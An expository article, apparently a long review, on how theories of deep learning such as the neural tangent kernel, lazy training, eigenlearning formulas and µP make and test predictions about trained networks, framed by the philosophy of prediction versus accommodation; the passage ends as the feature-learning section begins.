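# Theories of deep learning and the predictions they have made about trained networks

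## Neural network training and what counts as an advance prediction

Deep learning is the branch of machine learning that trains neural networks with many layers. It is the basis of current chatbots, image generators and protein-structure predictors. It grew mostly by trial and error, as engineers tried a design, kept it if it worked, and built it larger. Theories of deep learning try to explain why this works and to calculate how training will go before anyone trains a network. Several research programmes now have such theories, which start from different parts of mathematics and physics, and their advocates point to very different kinds of success. Judging those successes takes some familiarity with how a network trains and a standard for what counts as a prediction.

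### How a network trains

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. It works in stages called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, and passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Each weighted sum, together with its nonlinear function, is called a unit. A network's width is the number of units in a layer, and its depth is the number of layers. The quantities a network computes internally from an input are called its features. In an image classifier, a feature in an early layer might measure the strength of an edge at some angle, and one in a later layer might indicate the presence of fur.

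Training sets the weights. It needs examples (say, photographs with correct labels) and a loss, a single number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on those examples. It starts from an initialisation, usually a random one: the program draws each weight from a bell curve whose spread the engineer has chosen. The computer then works out the gradient, the direction of change in the weights that would raise the loss fastest, and moves all the weights a small step the opposite way:

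θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t))

Here θ stands for all the weights, L for the loss and ∇L for its gradient. The learning rate η sets the size of the step. Gradient descent repeats this step thousands or millions of times. In practice each step uses only a small random batch of examples, because using the full set would take too long.

A network with enough weights can reach a low loss by memorising its training examples and still fail on new ones, so engineers hold back some of the data, the test set, and measure performance there. Classical statistics suggested that larger models should do worse on this test, but larger networks tend to do better. In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, Nguyen (2026) lists this among the facts that make deep learning puzzling to theorists.

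A language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the loss is low when the model gives high probability to the token that actually came next. In later stages, together called post-training, engineers adjust the same weights so that the model follows instructions and gives answers that human raters prefer. The average pretraining loss is a single number, and an accurate forecast of it may be no help in predicting the answer a chatbot gives to a particular user on a particular day.

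### Known equations, unknown outcomes

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, point out that researchers can write down the architecture, data, loss and update rule exactly, and can record every weight and gradient during training. Deep learning theorists therefore don't have to infer the laws of motion from observation, as physicists did, because the source code specifies them. Simon, Kunin and colleagues see complexity as the obstacle to a theory.

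The training equations are complex for several reasons. A large model can have trillions of weights, and the update to each one depends on the current values of the others. The nonlinear functions are nested, so a theorist cannot calculate the effect of each weight separately and add up the results. Working out even one training step also requires the statistics of the examples, and nobody has a formula for the statistics of English prose or holiday photographs. In general, then, the only way to find out where the equations lead is to train the network. As a result, according to Nguyen, researchers mostly start from a setup that works reliably and explore outwards from it, and seldom derive a result first and then look for it.

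Theories of deep learning differ in what they leave out. Kernel and infinite-width theories describe the limit of infinitely wide layers, where the randomness of individual weights averages out and the mathematics becomes tractable. Statistical mechanics uses methods from the physics of gases and magnets to calculate how a typical network performs on typical data, ignoring the particular draw of weights and examples. Effective field theory starts from infinite width and adds corrections for the finite width of real networks. Singular learning theory studies the shape of the loss around trained solutions, where many different settings of the weights compute the same function. Circuit-level accounts, from the field of mechanistic interpretability, identify the components of a trained network that carry out particular computations.

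Simon and colleagues see the mathematical programmes as the physics of deep learning and interpretability as its biology. They require the mathematical programmes to make quantitative claims that simple, repeatable measurements can confirm or refute.

### Four questions for a claimed prediction

Every one of these programmes can produce a graph in which a theoretical curve runs neatly through experimental points. Such graphs vary enormously in what they are worth. Four questions help to sort them:

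1. Did someone state the result before anyone had observed it?
2. Did they derive it or fit it, and how many quantities did they first measure on the very network they were predicting?
3. On what network did they test it?
4. What was the target: the loss, a training setting, the network's internal structure, or its behaviour (what it outputs on given inputs)?

An *advance prediction* is a result that someone derives from a theory and states before anyone has observed it. A *post hoc explanation* is an account that someone builds after learning the result, partly to fit it. A *curve fit* is a formula fitted to past measurements and extended to new cases, without a derivation of why it holds.

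Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use Darwin's moth as their model of prediction. In 1862 Darwin came across an orchid from Madagascar that keeps its nectar at the bottom of a spur nearly 30 centimetres long. He reasoned that an insect with a tongue of matching length must live there to pollinate it. Naturalists found the moth more than four decades later. This is a clear case of advance prediction because Darwin had measured the orchid but no moths.

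Most theories of deep learning need some input from the network itself. Calculating the next ten thousand training steps from one number measured at the start is a much greater achievement than measuring the first half of a loss curve and extending it through the second half. *Predicting Deep Neural Network Training Outcomes from Early Training Telemetry* (2026) aims to forecast a run's final accuracy, or its outright failure, without deriving the forecast from a theory. It uses early signals, such as how noisy the gradients are and how fast the weights grow, from 23,788 training runs of three small image classifiers on two standard sets of small pictures. A good forecaster would save money by letting engineers stop runs that are likely to fail. It would not explain why noisy gradients go with bad outcomes, and each forecast needs measurements from the run in question.

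Theories of deep learning make simplifying assumptions, and a theorist can easily choose a test network that satisfies them. Agreement on a two-layer network with random inputs therefore mainly confirms that the algebra is right, and it takes agreement on a network that someone trained for use to confirm that the assumptions were harmless. Nguyen compares this with gravity, where the force that acts on a falling stone also holds the Moon in orbit, and finds few theories in deep learning that apply so far beyond the cases they started from. The two exceptions Nguyen picks out are the infinite-width limits, which have given engineers a rule for changing the learning rate as a model grows, and scaling laws, the fitted power laws that describe how loss falls as models, data and computing power increase.

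Some properties of trained networks are also harder to predict than others. Loss is an average over a huge number of examples, so the quirks of any one network largely cancel. Internal structure and behaviour vary more. Biderman and colleagues collect results showing that networks with the same recipe but different random initialisations can end up with different internal mechanisms, and that these differences affect how they handle unusual inputs. In one study they cite, by Tigges and colleagues (2024), the broad mechanism behind a language model's behaviour stayed the same across training and model sizes, while the particular components involved kept changing. A prediction about a specific neuron will therefore probably fail when the network is retrained from a different random seed, even if a prediction about the algorithm would have held.

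### Ten old runs and an eleventh

The difference between fitting and deriving is easiest to see in the smallest possible network: one weight w, an input x, an output wx, and a loss equal to half the squared error, averaged over the examples. Let h be the average of x², and let w* be the best value of the weight. A little calculus shows that the gradient is h(w − w*), so one step of gradient descent turns the error w − w* into

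(1 − ηh)(w − w*)

If ηh is between 0 and 2, the factor 1 − ηh is smaller than 1 in size and the error shrinks with every step. If ηh is larger than 2, the error flips sign and grows with every step, so training diverges. The largest usable learning rate is therefore 2/h.

An engineer who has never seen this calculation could instead find the limit by experiment on ten datasets. Suppose the root mean square of the inputs, s (so that h = s²), rises in even steps from 1 to 2 across the ten, and the largest usable learning rate falls from 2 to 0.5. A straight line fitted to the ten points accounts for 92% of the variation, which many people would accept. For an eleventh dataset with s = 3, the line gives a learning rate of about −1.1, which is nonsense. The derivation gives 2/9, or about 0.22, and requires measuring only the average squared input before training.

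An engineer who plotted the points on logarithmic axes, instead of fitting a straight line, would find a power law with exponent −2 and also arrive at 0.22. The curve fit and the derivation are equally good on this run, but their predictions differ when the training recipe changes. Suppose the eleventh run uses momentum, a common variant in which each step also repeats a fraction β of the step before. Redoing the stability calculation with the extra term gives a limit of 2(1 + β)/h, which is 0.42 when β is 0.9. The fitted power law still gives 0.22, since the ten old runs contain no information about momentum. The derivation can account for the change because it shows what the limit depends on.

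In a network with millions of weights, the loss's largest curvature in any direction takes the place of h. A theorist usually has to measure this curvature on the network itself, and it changes during training. The limit is still derived, but the claim is weaker because it depends on one measured number.

### Whether timing matters

Philosophers of science have argued since the nineteenth century over whether a theory gains more support from evidence it predicted than from evidence its inventor already had. They call fitting a theory to known evidence *accommodation*. *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the history. William Whewell thought that a theory could not correctly predict a surprising result by luck. John Stuart Mill thought that such predictions would impress only the ignorant. In the twentieth century, Karl Popper sided with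 Whewell. He held that a scientific theory must risk being wrong, and that a confirmation counts only if we would have expected a different result without the theory. Imre Lakatos applied the idea to whole research programmes, each with a hard core of claims that its members refuse to give up and a belt of auxiliary assumptions that they adjust when experiments go badly. He accepted these adjustments as long as the adjusted theory predicted some new fact, and counted it against a programme if its adjustments never did. His test suits deep learning well because its theorists constantly revise their assumptions.

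Timing alone is a strange criterion, though. Astronomers had known for decades about an oddity in Mercury's orbit when Einstein's general relativity accounted for it. Einstein apparently did not use the oddity in building the theory, and *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction* (Dellsén, 2025) cites the case to show that whatever is good about prediction can be present when the evidence is old. John Worrall built a rival account around this point. *Prediction and accommodation revisited* (2013) explicitly denies that the order of theory and evidence matters, and argues that the question is whether the theorist needed the evidence to build the theory. Ptolemy's Earth-centred astronomy could reproduce the backward loops that planets seem to make, but only by adding extra circles and adjusting them until they fit. In Copernicus's system the loops follow at once, because we watch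 the planets from a moving Earth. The loops had been known since antiquity and both theories fit them, but only Copernicus's gained much support from them. Votsis's *Objectivity in Confirmation* quotes Worrall's complaint about theories that fit by adjustment, which is that a determined theorist can build a system with the right consequences around any core idea.

Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober locate the danger in overfitting, which anyone who trains networks will recognise. Measurements contain noise, and a theory that matches them too closely has matched the noise. Their example has two scientists with the same data. Penny builds a theory on the first part and predicts the rest accurately, while Annie builds one with everything in hand. If we can inspect both theories, we can score them directly, and the history of how each came about adds nothing. The score that they use, which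 the statistician Hirotugu Akaike devised, is

log Pr(data | best-fitting version of the model) − k

where k is the number of adjustable quantities in the model. Each adjustable quantity costs a point. A polynomial with ten coefficients passes exactly through any ten runs, and its perfect fit means nothing. If we cannot see how Annie worked, Penny's success is a sign that Penny did not overfit. In Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, the conclusion is that accommodation is a bad method only when nothing in it guards against this risk.

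Some philosophers defend accommodation more strongly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Colin Howson's example of an urn of black and white tickets. Someone draws a large sample, finds a certain share of black tickets, and proposes that the urn holds about the same share. The hypothesis comes straight from the data, and the data support it very well. The example works because we already know what kind of process drawing tickets is. With neural networks, the form of the law is usually in doubt, so the data do not support a fitted exponent in the same way. Dellsén adds that data that existed before a hypothesis are less likely to have been faked to suit it. That is true, but faked data are a minor worry in a field where others can often rerun the experiment.

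Schindler's *Predictivism and avoidance of ad hoc-ness* gives the best reason for checking whether a prediction came before the evidence, and it is a practical one. Outsiders can seldom tell whether a theorist built a theory with particular evidence in mind, but they can rule it out if the evidence did not yet exist. Scientists disagree about whether correct predictions of new phenomena are better evidence for a theory than its explanations of known phenomena. In Schindler's survey, 54.7% of natural scientists and the same share of philosophers thought they were, compared with 36.4% of social scientists. More of the social scientists (42.5%) thought the two counted the same.

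It is especially hard to tell whether a theory of deep learning predicted a result in advance, because anyone can train a small network in minutes and a theorist who is deriving a loss curve has very likely seen one. This is a good reason to reserve the term "advance prediction" for results that someone both derived and stated beforehand. By Worrall's reasoning, a derivation that reproduces a known result with no adjustable quantities still deserves a good deal of credit, and much more than an explanation with three free parameters and a selected range of data.

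### What preregistration adds

One way to establish when a prediction was made is to deposit it, along with the plan for analysing the data, in a public registry before seeing any results. *The Preregistration Revolution* (Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues, 2017) argues for this practice, called preregistration, drawing mainly on psychology and medicine. Researchers who look at their data first have many reasonable choices about what to exclude and what to compare, and what they see biases them towards the choices that produce a finding. Afterwards they believe they expected the result all along. Registering the plan fixes those choices before the researchers see the data.

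Machine learning has its own versions of the problem. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023) lists unreported random seeds, computing budgets and settings that change the outcome, decisions that make a task artificially easy, and accidental reuse of test data. In tests of theory, another could be the choice of which stretch of a loss curve to fit with a straight line. A registered prediction also needs a rule for judging it, as the *Reply to Ledgerwood*, a short defence of pre-registration, insists. The reply compares a registered success to a basketball player calling a bank shot before taking it.

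The evidence that preregistration improves science is limited. Nosek and colleagues conceded that there was not yet enough experimental proof, and relied on correlations such as the sharp drop in positive results from one group of clinical trials once researchers had to register their main outcomes. Rubin's *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias* reports a 2026 study by Blank and colleagues of 351 researchers presenting conference posters. Those who had preregistered found their results no more or less expected afterwards than the others did (a correlation of −0.01). This counts against the claim that preregistration prevents hindsight bias, but preregistration still lets other people look up what the researcher wrote and when.

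Registration also makes failures visible. In *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of pretraining with a full public ledger, 22 registered predictions passed, 12 failed and 8 could not be scored. But a registered prediction can come true for reasons unrelated to the theory behind it, so it still matters whether someone derived it from the theory or guessed.

### Predicting, intervening, designing

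The field as a whole does poorly by these standards. Biderman and colleagues complain that researchers describe trained models in great detail but rarely predict, before training, what a model will do. The main exception they cite is pretraining loss, which researchers can forecast with scaling laws. Laboratories use these forecasts to plan large training runs and to notice when one is going wrong.

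They propose three abilities as signs of progress, each harder than the one before. *Predicting* training means forecasting a property of the model from its training setup before the run ends, and ideally before it starts. *Intervening* means noticing that a run is heading somewhere undesirable and redirecting it. *Designing* means choosing the properties first and then constructing a procedure that reliably produces them. They give a good example of intervention from Chen and colleagues (2024), who saw that language models develop an internal representation of syntax rather suddenly, changed when this happened, and so confirmed that it brought on a later jump in grammatical ability. For design they offer mostly unsolved problems. For example, no known training method makes an image generator show women in each profession at the rate found in official labour statistics, and putting women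 into the training pictures at that rate does not achieve it.

Biderman and colleagues acknowledge that the ranking measures control over training, which is not quite the same as understanding. Someone could forecast a property by fitting a curve to old runs, or find a good recipe by searching through enough configurations, without knowing why it worked. They regard the three abilities as necessary for a scientific theory but not enough to establish one. Their idea of prediction is also broader than advance prediction, because it includes forecasts based on a run's own early signals.

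Biderman and colleagues give most praise to a case about memorisation, the tendency of language models to reproduce passages of their training data word for word. The researchers who built Pythia, a family of openly released language models, said before running their experiments that they expected a model to be more likely to memorise text that appeared late in training. The first results showed no effect of order, but later teams with refined methods found the predicted effect. Biderman and colleagues count this as science working as it should, and in one respect it is, because the hypothesis was on record and could have failed. But the hypothesis came from intuition about training rather than a calculation, gave a direction but no number, and passed only after the method had changed. A sceptic would want to know how many other methods people tried in between.

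No one has yet solved the more specific problem of predicting which passages a large model will memorise from a set of training data in a fixed order. In 2023, Biderman and several co-authors tried to do this without fully training the large model, using smaller models and partly trained copies of the large one. The partly trained copies gave better forecasts than the smaller models, but neither method was good enough.

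## The kernel limit: networks whose features stay fixed

The one-weight network wx has a simple training equation because its output changes in proportion to its weight. Deeper networks lack this property, but Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) showed in *Neural Tangent Kernel* that it holds to a very good approximation when the layers are extremely wide. They proved that gradient descent then turns the network into kernel regression, an older statistical method that predicts the answer for a new input from its similarity to the training inputs. Statisticians understand kernel regression well, so theorists could calculate training curves and test errors for a class of deep networks. The proof also implies that the features of such a network barely change during training, and most of the argument about this programme is over whether this limitation is too severe.

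### From a network to a kernel

Write f(x; θ) for the network's output on an input x, and θ₀ for its initial weights. As long as the weights stay close to θ₀, a first-order expansion approximates the output well:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

The gradient ∇f(x; θ₀) measures how sensitive the output on x is to each weight. The approximation is linear in the weights but can be a complicated function of x.

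Now take one training step. If the loss is half the sum of squared errors, gradient descent moves the weights by −η Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ), where yᵢ is the correct answer for training example xᵢ. Multiplying this movement by the sensitivities at some other input x gives the change in the output there:

Δf(x) ≈ −η Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ) (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ), where K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

K is the neural tangent kernel, or NTK. It is large for two inputs when the network's outputs on both respond to the same weights in the same way, so correcting an error on one also shifts the output on the other. For small steps this equation holds in any network, but it is usually little help because K depends on the weights and so changes at every step.

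A toy network shows why width stops K from changing. It has one hidden layer of N units and no nonlinear function. Unit j multiplies the input by b_j, the output layer multiplies the result by a_j, and the network adds everything up and divides by √N:

f(x) = (1/√N) Σⱼ aⱼ bⱼ x

This is a straight line with slope g = (1/√N) Σ aⱼbⱼ. Its kernel is s·x·x′, where s is the average of aⱼ² + bⱼ² over the units. If the initial weights are drawn from a standard normal distribution, s starts close to 2 in a wide network. In the limit of small gradient descent steps, s² − 4g²/N stays constant throughout training. If s starts at 2 and training raises the slope from 0 to 1, s ends at 2√(1 + 1/N), a rise of 41% for a single unit, 0.5% for 100 units and 0.005% for 10,000. In a wide network, each weight moves by an amount of order 1/√N, too little to change the hidden features bⱼx noticeably, but the combined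 effect of these movements is enough to raise the slope by 1.

Jacot and colleagues proved the same for deep networks with nonlinear functions. As the layers widen, the kernel at initialisation approaches a fixed limit that depends only on the depth, the nonlinear function and the spread of the initial weights, and in that limit it stays constant during training. Their proof makes the layers infinitely wide one after another. In *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (2019), Lee, Xiao and colleagues widened all the layers together and proved that the gap between the real network and its linear approximation shrinks at least as fast as 1/√width. Their proof requires a fixed training set and a learning rate below 2/(λ_min + λ_max), where λ_min and λ_max are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of the kernel.

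### Which errors shrink first

Once K is constant, training is a linear problem. The errors on the training examples form a list of numbers, and any such list is a sum of special patterns, the eigenvectors of K, which K merely multiplies by a number, the eigenvalue λ. Gradient descent shrinks each pattern independently of the others:

errorᵢ(t) = errorᵢ(0) × e^(−λᵢt)

Here t is the learning rate times the number of steps. For 512 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, Jacot and colleagues calculated the first three eigenvalues as 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. At a learning rate of 1, the first component of the error halves in about 15 steps, the second in about 640 and the third in about 890. The first component is nearly the same for every image, so the network gets the average answer right long before it can tell the digits apart.

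To test the formula, they trained networks of width 100, 1,000 and 10,000 on a target that differed from the initial output only along the second pattern. In the infinite-width limit, the error should shrink along a straight line without disturbing the other patterns. Wider networks stayed closer to that line. Narrow ones appeared to learn faster than the formula predicts, probably because their kernels grew during training, as s does in the toy network.

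If training continues until the errors vanish, the network's prediction for a new input is the kernel regression answer plus a random term left over from the initial weights. The kernel regression answer is a combination of the training labels with coefficients that come entirely from K. The kernel and the initial outputs are enough to calculate the prediction, or the state of the network at any earlier moment, without training anything. Lee and colleagues trained 100 networks with three hidden layers of 8,192 units on 128 examples, and both the average output and its spread followed the calculated curves. For a network of width 2,048 trained on 256 small photographs, the calculation tracked individual outputs and even individual weights. The kernel measured on the actual network gave a better match than the infinite-width formula.

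Their most realistic test used a residual network, a standard type of image classifier, with 1,024 channels per layer (the convolutional counterpart of width). They trained both this network and its linear approximation on all 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and the two runs agreed closely. But the agreement gets worse as the training set grows, and restoring it requires a wider network.

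### Lazy training

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, gave this regime its name, lazy training, and argued that width is not the underlying cause. Almost any model trains lazily if its output starts near zero and an engineer multiplies that output by a large constant α. Tiny movements of the weights then suffice to reach the target. They derived a condition that guarantees it, which is that the following ratio must be much smaller than 1 at initialisation:

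(distance from output to target) × (curvature of the output in the weights) / (slope of the output in the weights)²

Multiplying the output by α multiplies the curvature by α and the squared slope by α², so the ratio falls as 1/α.

Width has this effect only because of the customary division by √N. If the toy network divides by N instead, and the learning rate rises in proportion to N, the same calculation gives s² − 4g² as the constant quantity. The kernel then grows by 41% at every width. This scaling lets very wide networks keep learning features, and it is the starting point of maximal update parameterization (µP), the subject of the next section.

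### A formula for test error

A constant kernel also makes it possible to calculate how well the network does on new data. The calculation uses the eigenfunctions of the kernel over the whole distribution of inputs instead of patterns over a training set. For common kernels, the large eigenvalues tend to belong to simple functions that vary slowly. The target is a sum of eigenfunctions with coefficients vᵢ, and the network's error on new data depends on how much of each one it recovers from n training examples.

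Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression*, answered it with methods from statistical physics, building on work from around 2000. Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, reached an equivalent formula with little more than linear algebra. They define the learnability of each eigenfunction as a number between 0 and 1:

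ℓᵢ = λᵢ / (λᵢ + κ)

The constant κ is the same for every eigenfunction and follows from the condition Σℓᵢ + δ/κ = n, where δ is the ridge parameter, a penalty that engineers can add to discourage overfitting. For noise-free labels, the average squared error on new data is then

E₀ × Σᵢ (1 − ℓᵢ)² vᵢ², where E₀ = n / (n − Σℓᵢ²)

With no ridge penalty, the learnabilities of the eigenfunctions add up to n, the number of training examples, so each example adds one unit of learnability to be shared among the eigenfunctions. This conservation law is exact, but the error formula assumes that the kernel's features behave like random Gaussian features with the same statistics, which theorists have checked only by experiment.

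For a kernel with 100 equal eigenvalues, 50 noise-free examples and no ridge penalty, the learnabilities ℓᵢ are equal and sum to 50, so each is 0.5. On average the network recovers half of each coefficient, which leaves an error of a quarter of the target's squared size. The fitted coefficients also vary with the choice of examples, which multiplies this error by E₀ = 50/(50 − 25) = 2, so the total error is half the target's squared size. With 75 examples the total is a quarter, and with 100 it is zero.

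Real kernels have very unequal eigenvalues. Suppose 10 of the 100 are a hundred times larger than the rest. With the same 50 examples, a target made only of the 10 favoured functions has an error of about 0.03% of its squared size, and one made only of the other 90 has an error of about 69%. Canatar and colleagues call the preference for large eigenvalues spectral bias, and the degree to which a target lies among the favoured functions task-model alignment. Each of the first few examples here raises the error on an unfavoured target by about 8%, because the fit wrongly attributes the target's values to the favoured functions. Simon and colleagues used this to explain puzzling curves in earlier experiments. The effect differs from double descent, in which error rises and then falls near the point where a model can just fit its data. Statistical mechanics also explains double descent.

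The formula can also identify tasks that are impractical to learn in the kernel limit. One is parity, the task of deciding whether a string of d plus and minus ones contains an odd number of plus ones. Simon and colleagues showed that the number of examples needed to learn parity in this limit grows exponentially with d for a fully connected network, in which every unit takes input from every unit in the layer before. At d = 21, the network needs more than half a million examples to bring the error down to a quarter.

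### Predicted and measured learning curves

Canatar and colleagues tested the formula on real images by using kernel regression, with the kernel of a two-layer network, to separate 0s from 1s and 8s from 9s in MNIST. The predicted curves of error against training-set size ran through the measured points for both tasks. The theory also explains why the 8s and 9s need more examples. The eigenvalues are almost the same for both tasks, but the 0–1 labels lie much more in the top eigenfunctions. The formula also matched a trained network with 50,000 hidden units on a simple artificial task, until the training set became large enough for the finite width to matter. Simon and colleagues found good agreement for networks with only 500 units per layer on artificial tasks and on two-class versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10.

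These calculations need the eigenvalues and eigenfunctions of the kernel, which researchers obtain numerically from a large sample of labelled data. Wei, Hu and Steinhardt (2022), in *More Than a Toy*, asked whether the training set alone could suffice, and turned to a formula from 1978 called generalised cross-validation:

test error ≈ training error / (average of δ/(δ + μᵢ))²

The μᵢ are the eigenvalues of the kernel matrix for the training examples. When the kernel is flexible enough to fit the training data closely, the average is small, and the formula scales up the misleadingly low training error. They proved that the resulting estimate converges to the true error under a condition from random matrix theory.

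They tested it on kernels measured on residual networks of 18 to 101 layers, some with random weights and some pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The estimates were accurate across a wide range of training-set sizes and ridge penalties. Several better-known theories failed on the same problems. Many classical bounds depend on the overall size of the fitted weights relative to √n, which rose with more data while the real error fell.

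Wei and colleagues predicted the error of kernel regression, not of the network itself. They also measured the gap between the two by fine-tuning the same pretrained networks (continuing to train all their weights on the new task). On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, fine-tuning gave 15.9% error, the kernel 19.0%, and a linear fit to the network's last layer 33.9%. On a set of food photographs the figures were 15.3%, 21.3% and 33.7%. The kernel came much closer to fine-tuning than the last-layer fit did, but using its error to forecast the fine-tuned network's would overestimate it by about a fifth on CIFAR-100 and two-fifths on the food photographs.

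In *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025) make their predictions without building a kernel matrix. They start with the covariance of the raw pixels, which gives a set of principal directions and the variance γᵢ of the data along each. Their central claim is that the kernel's eigenfunctions are approximately Hermite polynomials in these directions. Hermite polynomials are uncorrelated with one another on Gaussian data. Each eigenvalue is proportional to a product of variances. A polynomial that multiplies directions 1 and 3, for example, has the eigenvalue c₂γ₁γ₃, where c₂ depends only on the kernel and the typical size of an input.

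They proved this for Gaussian data in two limiting cases. Photographs are not Gaussian, but the approximation worked well on CIFAR-5m, ImageNet and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), and together with the test-error formula it gave accurate learning curves. The calculation still needs the labels to work out how much of the target lies in each polynomial. Karkada and colleagues also trained ordinary networks whose features do change, and these learned the polynomials in the order the kernel theory gives. The theory does not cover such networks, so this result has been observed but not derived.

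### Where real networks do better

In *Analyzing Finite Neural Networks*, Seleznova and Kutyniok (2020) varied the depth, width and initial weights of fully connected networks and found that the kernel limit holds only under certain conditions. When the initial weights are large enough for gradients to explode from layer to layer, the kernel's variation between random initialisations grows exponentially with the ratio of depth to width, and the kernel changes substantially during training. With smaller weights the kernel stays steady, but gradients fade with depth and the network soon becomes impossible to train.

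A network that can train lazily may still do much better with ordinary training. Chizat and colleagues trained widened versions of two standard image classifiers on CIFAR-10 in both the usual way and the lazy regime. VGG-11 reached 89.7% test accuracy with usual training and 61.7% with lazy training, while a residual network reached 91.0% and 56.7%. The comparison is unfair to kernels because the lazy networks had not finished learning, reaching only 61.0% and 55.0% accuracy on their training images.

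In *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020) avoided the problem by solving the infinite-width kernel exactly. They compared three designs: fully connected networks, convolutional networks (which scan the image with small filters), and convolutional networks with a final pooling step that averages over positions. Computing the kernel matrix for CIFAR-10 took around 1,200 hours of GPU time for the most demanding design. The table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-10 for one common way of scaling the weights.

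| Design | Network, plain training | Network, tuned training | Infinite-width NTK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 46.2% | 55.4% | 58.3% |
| Convolutional, no pooling | 60.7% | 77.5% | 66.8% |
| Convolutional, pooling | 80.6% | 82.4% | 77.0% |

Plain training means a small constant learning rate. Tuned training uses early stopping, a larger learning rate, and weight decay, which penalises large weights. The kernel outperforms the fully connected network in both cases. With plain training, the network does worse mainly because its output depends on its random initial weights, and averaging 64 such networks closes the gap. Pooled convolutional networks outperform their kernel even with plain training. The middle row is the most informative because the network does worse than the kernel under the conditions the theory assumes, but better by more than ten points with the methods engineers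 normally use. Two of those methods, large learning rates and weight decay, break the match between networks and kernels.

In *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022) found that in realistic settings, error fell significantly faster with training set size for networks than for their kernels. This was true of both the infinite-width kernel and the kernel measured on the network at initialisation. Taking the kernel after some initial training on a fixed number of examples did not close the gap. This difference in scaling exponents is a more serious discrepancy than a few points of accuracy because its effect grows with the data. If one error falls as n^(−0.5) and another as n^(−0.3), a hundred times more data divides the first by 10 and the second by only about 4.

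### The case for kernels anyway

Defenders of the programme reply that kernels show many of the same puzzling behaviours as deep networks and can be solved mathematically. Kernels can also fit random labels and still generalise well on real ones. Simon and colleagues applied their formula to a 2020 finding that a network's test performance after a given number of steps hardly depends on the size of the training set until the network has fitted that set. In the kernel calculation, training time limits performance at first, then the amount of data does, and the change is sharp. The curves for a residual network on CIFAR-10 and a kernel on MNIST have the same shape. The explanation came after the finding, and it covers only the shape of the curves because the two experiments used different data.

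A stronger reply is that a network may train almost linearly once it already has good features. The results of Wei and colleagues suggest this, since kernels from pretrained networks came fairly close to fine-tuning. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2023), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, extended the kernel analysis to Adam, the optimiser that most language models use, and tested it on 14 language tasks. Fine-tuning often followed kernel dynamics when they posed the task as filling in a missing word, which the model had learned to do in pretraining. Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, applied the kernel equation one step at a time to track how training on one answer changes the probability of others. They offered an explanation for an effect other researchers had already noticed, that a common method of preference training can eventually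 make even the preferred answers less likely.

This evidence supports a narrower theory than the original. Pretraining has to produce the features first, and the kernel limit cannot describe how it does so. The experiments of Malladi and colleagues also dealt mainly with small training sets, which can be fit with little change in the weights. The step-by-step method of Ren and Sutherland does not require the kernel to stay constant for a whole run, so its success is weaker evidence that fine-tuning is linear.

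### The four questions

These papers mostly report a derivation and its experimental test together, so outsiders cannot confirm which came first. This matters less than usual here because the formulas for training dynamics and test error have no adjustable quantities, so they pass Worrall's test either way.

They are derivations, but they require different amounts of information. Canatar and colleagues used all the kernel's eigenvalues and the labels of the whole dataset, and Wei and colleagues had to carry out the fit before they could estimate its error. Karkada and colleagues came closest to a calculation that starts from the data.

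Tests on trained networks support the kernel theory less strongly than tests on kernel regression do. The theory's predictions match very wide networks extremely well when they are trained with small learning rates on modest image sets, the conditions under which the theorems apply. In the 2020 and 2022 comparisons, which went outside those conditions, the kernel gave the wrong accuracy and the wrong rate of improvement.

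Most of the successful predictions concern average error. The training formula goes further and predicts a particular network's output on a particular input, and Lee and colleagues confirmed these predictions for their wide networks in 2019. The limit also implies that the features and the kernel stay as they were at initialisation, but in the more realistic networks that Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran examined, the kernel kept changing through most of training.

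## The feature-learning limit: predicting how to train larger models

Very wide networks can learn features instead of training lazily. In the toy network of the last section, dividing the output by N instead of √N, and raising the learning rate to match, made the kernel grow by 41% at every width. Deep networks also have an infinite-width limit in which features keep changing. Working out how to reach this limit produced µP, a set of rules for scaling initial weights and learning rates with width. Probably the most useful prediction in deep learning theory is that an engineer who follows these rules can find the best learning rate on a small model and reuse it on a much wider one.

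### From one hidden layer to many

When the toy network divides by N, the gradient for each hidden weight bⱼ is of order 1/N and the learning rate is of order N. These factors cancel, so each hidden feature moves by about the same amount at any width. Several groups had analysed this limit for networks with one hidden layer and called it the mean-field limit, a term from physics for systems in which each part responds only to the average of all the others.

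Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, extended it to deep networks by studying a family of training recipes. Each recipe specifies how the initial weights, the updates in each layer and the learning rate scale with width. They excluded recipes in which some quantity grows without bound as the network widens or the output never changes, and proved that every other recipe leads either to the kernel limit or to a limit with changing features, but not both. The theorem covers fully connected networks with certain smooth nonlinear functions, trained for a number of steps that does not grow with width.

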